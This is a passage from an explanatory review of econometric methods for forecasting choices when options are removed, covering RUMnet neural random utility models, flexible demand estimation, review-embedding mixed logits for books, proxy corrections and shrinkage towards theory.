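Aboutaleb and colleagues argue that analysts usually know a good deal about the measured part of utility, for instance that people dislike long waits, but much less about the random part, such as which options belong in the same nest or how tastes vary. The researchers therefore leave the measured part to the analyst and describe algorithms that search for the best random part. The algorithms compare nested or mixed logits by *cross-validation*, which repeatedly fits a model to some of the data and tests it on the rest. They search only among specifications that people can interpret.

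The selected model is still a nested or mixed logit, so it forecasts choices after a closure in the usual way. Cross-validation couldn't distinguish between the competing nests for the three clinics unless something like waiting times had varied in the records. Even then, it would test only choices among the original clinics.

Doudchenko and Drynkin (2020), in *Estimation of Discrete Choice Models*, use machine learning at a different stage. They first use it to predict how choice probabilities vary with people's characteristics, which would give, say, the shares of clinics A, B and C among 70-year-olds without a car. They then fit a utility model to those predicted shares. They keep the utility model because a purely predictive method has no past examples to train on if, for example, an industry has always had three firms and two of them now want to merge.

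When a clinic closes, however, the utility model may add nothing. If it is a plain logit with a constant for each clinic, it scales up the predicted shares of A and B, as Raval and colleagues did with their classifiers. The utility model makes a difference when an attribute changes, or when a mixed logit lets tastes vary among 70-year-olds without a car. Doudchenko and Drynkin tested the method on simulated price elasticities, where its error was about 65 percent smaller than that of a standard method with the correct formula. They attribute the gap mainly to the standard method's calculations, which sometimes failed to converge.

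### Neural networks that remain random utility models

Aouad and Désir (2022), in *Representing Random Utility Choice Models with Neural Networks*, introduce a model called RUMnet. One neural network calculates a person's utility from an option, using the attributes of both. Other networks supply attributes that nobody recorded, in several versions for the options and several for the person. For each combination of versions, RUMnet calculates every option's utility u and applies the logit formula. It then averages the results:

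P(i | S) = the average, over all combinations, of exp(u_i) / (sum over j in S of exp(u_j))

With five versions of each kind, this is an average of 25 logits. If C closes, the analyst deletes it from all 25 and averages again. Neither A's share nor B's can then fall, as in any random utility model. Aouad and Désir prove that every RUMnet is consistent with random utility, and that RUMnets can approximate any random utility model that meets McFadden and Train's conditions as closely as desired.

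On real data they tested RUMnet only with random hold-out samples. The table gives the share of choices each model predicted correctly.

| Model | Swissmetro survey | Expedia hotel searches |
|---|---|---|
| Multinomial logit | 62.3% | 30.6% |
| Random forest | 77.6% | 30.9% |
| Logit with a neural network for utility | 77.1% | 41.2% |
| RUMnet | 79.3% | 42.5% |

The forest had a better log score than RUMnet on the Swissmetro survey. Most of RUMnet's lead over the ordinary logit came from making utility a nonlinear function of the attributes, since the third model also does this and scored nearly as well as RUMnet. But the third model satisfies IIA among people with the same recorded characteristics, and RUMnet need not. Their predictions for a closure could therefore differ sharply, and these tests don't show which would be right.

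One of the RUMnet simulations comes closer to testing new choice sets. Each customer chose from five products, drawn at random from a range of up to 100. As the range grew, the forest became hardly better than random guessing, while RUMnet stayed close to the true model. A range of 100 products gives about 75 million possible sets of five, so almost every test customer faced a set absent from the training data. However, all the products had appeared in training, and the simulated customers followed a logit, a special case of RUMnet.

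*RUM-NN* (2025) describes another network of this kind, which simulates the random part of utility from any distribution the analyst picks. With linear utility, the network matched the logit and probit on both training and held-out data from the Swissmetro survey.

### Estimating demand without a utility function

*Market counterfactuals and the specification of multiproduct demand* (Compiani, 2022) directly estimates how market shares depend on prices, using flexible polynomials. It keeps some restrictions from consumer theory, such as requiring demand to move in only one direction when certain variables rise. The method doesn't assume that each person picks one favourite product, so it allows for shoppers who overlook products or buy two that go together.

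Compiani applied the flexible method to strawberries in Californian supermarkets. It predicted that shops would pass on much less of a tax on organic strawberries than a mixed logit predicted. The two methods gave almost the same estimate of the market power shops gain from selling both organic and non-organic strawberries when the mixed logit had a constant for each product, but not when it had fewer constants. A flexible model can therefore help an analyst decide when a simpler one is good enough.

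Neither exercise removed a product. Withdrawing organic strawberries is like raising their price until nobody buys them, and that price is probably far above any in the data. The restrictions determine whether demand rises or falls at such prices, but not how quickly it changes as the price increases.

The number of parameters also grows quickly with the number of products. According to *Choice Models and Permutation Invariance*, Compiani could estimate his model for only two products, and a different flexible method needed more than 100,000 markets for 50 products.

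Symmetry restrictions reduce this problem. Suppose A's share is f(A; B, C), where the letters stand for the clinics' attributes. Symmetry means that swapping the rivals leaves A's share unchanged, so f(A; C, B) equals f(A; B, C), and that the same function gives B's share as f(B; A, C). The analyst then estimates one function instead of three, using every clinic's records. One way to build such a function is to convert each rival's attributes into scores and add the scores across rivals. If C closes, the analyst removes its scores from the total, and if D opens, the analyst adds D's scores.

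This method provides a rule for both removals and additions, but it isn't utility maximisation, because a symmetric function can predict that A will lose patients when C closes. It also treats D as a typical clinic with D's measured attributes, so it would not account for an unusually good reputation. The test of this method on a new product, described earlier, used simulated shoppers.

*Penalized GMM Framework for Inference on Functionals of Nonparametric Instrumental Variable Estimators* applies a related simplification to soft drinks and estimates that demand is about 20 percent more sensitive to price than a logit model implies. In its simulations, 95 percent confidence intervals contained the true elasticity only 31 to 55 percent of the time without a correction for the bias that machine learning introduces, compared with 91 to 95 percent of the time with the correction. These results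 concern price changes, not product removals.

In *Integrable Elasticity via Neural Demand Potentials*, Heredia and Roncel (2026) impose a weaker restriction, *integrability*. Economists usually use the word for demand that could have come from utility maximisation, but Heredia and Roncel require only that all the price elasticities come from one demand function. If a shop raises the price of beer A and then of beer B, sales must end up the same as if it had raised B's price first. Elasticities estimated separately can violate this. As Heredia and Roncel point out, any sufficiently smooth model of demand satisfies the restriction. It therefore does little to predict where customers go when a shop stops selling a beer. On supermarket data, their neural network predicted beer sales outside the training sample better than a simpler standard model, and its elasticities were more stable. They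 warn that these elasticities may not be the true effects of price changes.

### From book reviews to a second choice

The book experiment by Compiani and colleagues is a real test on removed options. Their method keeps the mixed logit but learns the products' attributes from text or images. With customer reviews, it works like this:

1. A pretrained language model converts each book's reviews into an *embedding*, a long list of numbers. Books with similar reviews get similar lists.
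2. A standard statistical technique, principal component analysis, condenses the lists into six numbers per book that capture the main differences among the ten books.
3. The analyst fits mixed logits in which people can differ in their taste for some of these six numbers or for price. An algorithm picks the version with the best fit after a penalty for extra parameters. It chose the first two numbers, which roughly separate fiction from non-fiction and fantasy from mystery.
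4. The analyst estimates this model from first choices alone. Prices and positions on the page were random, so the data show which books gain when another becomes dearer or moves down the list.
5. To forecast what happens when *Dopamine Detox* disappears, the analyst gives more weight to the tastes of people likely to have chosen it, deletes the book and recalculates the probabilities.

The table compares some of the forecasts with what people chose after losing their first choice. The mixed logit with listed attributes could use genre, length and year of publication instead of the reviews.

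| Book removed | Book chosen instead | Observed | Logit | Mixed logit, listed attributes | Mixed logit, reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Dopamine Detox* | *Don't Believe Everything You Think* | 35.3% | 14.3% | 22.0% | 26.6% |
| *Dopamine Detox* | *The Art of Letting Go* | 24.9% | 10.6% | 14.2% | 16.9% |
| *Please Tell Me* | *The Inmate* | 32.5% | 15.3% | 16.2% | 17.3% |
| *The Ashes & The Star Cursed King* | *The Serpent & The Wings of Night* | 27.5% | 8.2% | 12.3% | 10.4% |

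Over all pairs of books, the error was 23 percent smaller than the logit's for the review model, 12 percent smaller for the model with listed attributes, and 7 percent smaller for the best-fitting model based on cover images. Even the review model greatly underpredicted switching to the closest substitutes, as the hospital models did. The two books in the last row belong to the same fantasy series, yet the review model predicted that more readers would switch from one to each of three mystery novels than to the other book in the series.

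Compiani and colleagues also found that text and images helped explain purchases in 40 product categories on Amazon, but they had no second-choice data there to check the forecasts against. With this method, reviews or a description can place a new book near similar ones, but the analyst still has to guess its alternative-specific constant.

### Correcting for poorly measured attributes

The numbers from the reviews are only proxies for whatever readers care about. Christensen and Compiani (2026) show in *From Unstructured Data to Demand Counterfactuals* that poor proxies bring a mixed logit's predictions closer to IIA. If the numbers have little to do with readers' tastes, the estimated model will show little variation in people's taste for them. A mixed logit with no such variation is a plain logit, which satisfies IIA.

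Their correction uses the errors the model makes on first choices. Suppose *The Serpent & The Wings of Night* becomes dearer and the other book in the series gains more readers than the model predicted. This suggests that the model has underestimated switching between the two. The corrected forecast is

the average over people of (k_i + the sum over books j of c_ij × (d_ij − P_ij))

Here k_i is the original forecast for person i, d_ij is 1 if they chose book j and 0 otherwise, and P_ij is the model's predicted probability of that choice. The weights c_ij convert errors in predicting first choices into the error they imply in the forecast. The analyst can calculate the weights from the fitted model without estimating it again.

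Christensen and Compiani applied this correction to the same experiment. The uncorrected review model identified the closest substitute for four of the ten books, and the corrected model did so for seven. Random guessing would get about one. The correction fixed three cases, including the fantasy series. In all three, the uncorrected model had predicted *Please Tell Me*, the most popular book overall. These results from real choices are encouraging, but they cover only ten books and measure only whether the model ranked the right book first, not whether it predicted shares accurately.

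The correction can fail if the original model is too far from the truth. In simulations, the share of 95 percent intervals that contained the true diversion ratio fell from 96 to 82 percent as the proxies got worse. With perfect proxies, the correction made the estimates slightly noisier. Because the analyst adds the correction after fitting the model, the corrected forecast may not be one that any random utility model could produce. For example, the formula could make a small diversion ratio negative.

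### Shrinking towards theory

RUMnet can never predict that A will lose patients when C closes, however many past closures had that effect. *Shrinkage* treats theory as a starting point that enough data can override. Suppose the logit puts the diversion ratio from C to A at 62.5 percent and the authority also surveys n of C's patients. It could combine the two as

forecast = (n × survey share + m × 62.5) / (n + m)

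where m is the number of patients the logit is worth. Let m be 12. If eight of ten patients say they would go to A, the forecast is 70.5 percent. If 375 of 500 say so, it is 74.7 percent, almost the same as the survey's 75.

If the true ratio is 75 percent, the logit's error and the standard error of a survey of 12 patients are both 12.5 points. Averaging the two estimates reduces the typical error to 8.8 points. In this example 12 is the best value for m, but the authority could work that out only if it already knew the logit's error. Past closures could help it estimate that error, but hold-out tests on the old choice set could not, because the logit fits the old shares perfectly.

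Heredia and Roncel use a form of shrinkage to train their network. They penalise it when a beer's sales appear to rise with its own price, or when one beer's price has an unusually large effect on another's sales, but strong enough evidence outweighs the penalty. The combined hospital forecast also mixed an economic model with machine learning, but each model's weight was the same for every patient, however few similar patients were in the records.

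A large dataset can also override a true restriction. Given enough records like those in Athey's hotel example, such a model could estimate that higher prices attract guests, and adding more of these records would make the error worse.

### Whether flexibility brings back the wide bounds

A model that can represent any pattern of tastes seems to have the same problem as utility maximisation alone. If the only data were the three clinics' old shares, RUMnets that fitted them equally well could put A's share anywhere between 50 and 70 percent after the closure. The software would still report a single number, which would depend on factors such as network size and when training stopped.

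Analysts normally have more than one set of shares. They learned a good deal from random prices about which books were close substitutes, and they can learn even more about clinics from temporary closures. A shared utility function also lets them apply what they learn about waiting times from one clinic's records to all the others. Aouad and Désir prove a limit on how much worse RUMnet can do on new choices than on its training data, but their proof assumes that the same process generates both, and a first-ever closure changes that process.

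The available data limit how well this reply works. Compiani and colleagues attribute their failure with the fantasy series to too little variation in first choices. *Reinterpreting demand estimation* (2025) shows that even demand models without a fixed functional form assume that the relationship between counterfactual outcomes is identical across markets. It calls this assumption strong but necessary for predicting what would happen in a particular market.

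An analyst can check how well the data determine a forecast by training the model several times, with different starting values and network sizes, and keeping the versions that fit about equally well. If their forecasts of A's share after the closure range from 52 to 68 percent, the data do not determine that share precisely. Close agreement would be more reassuring, although all the versions could still share a mistaken assumption.
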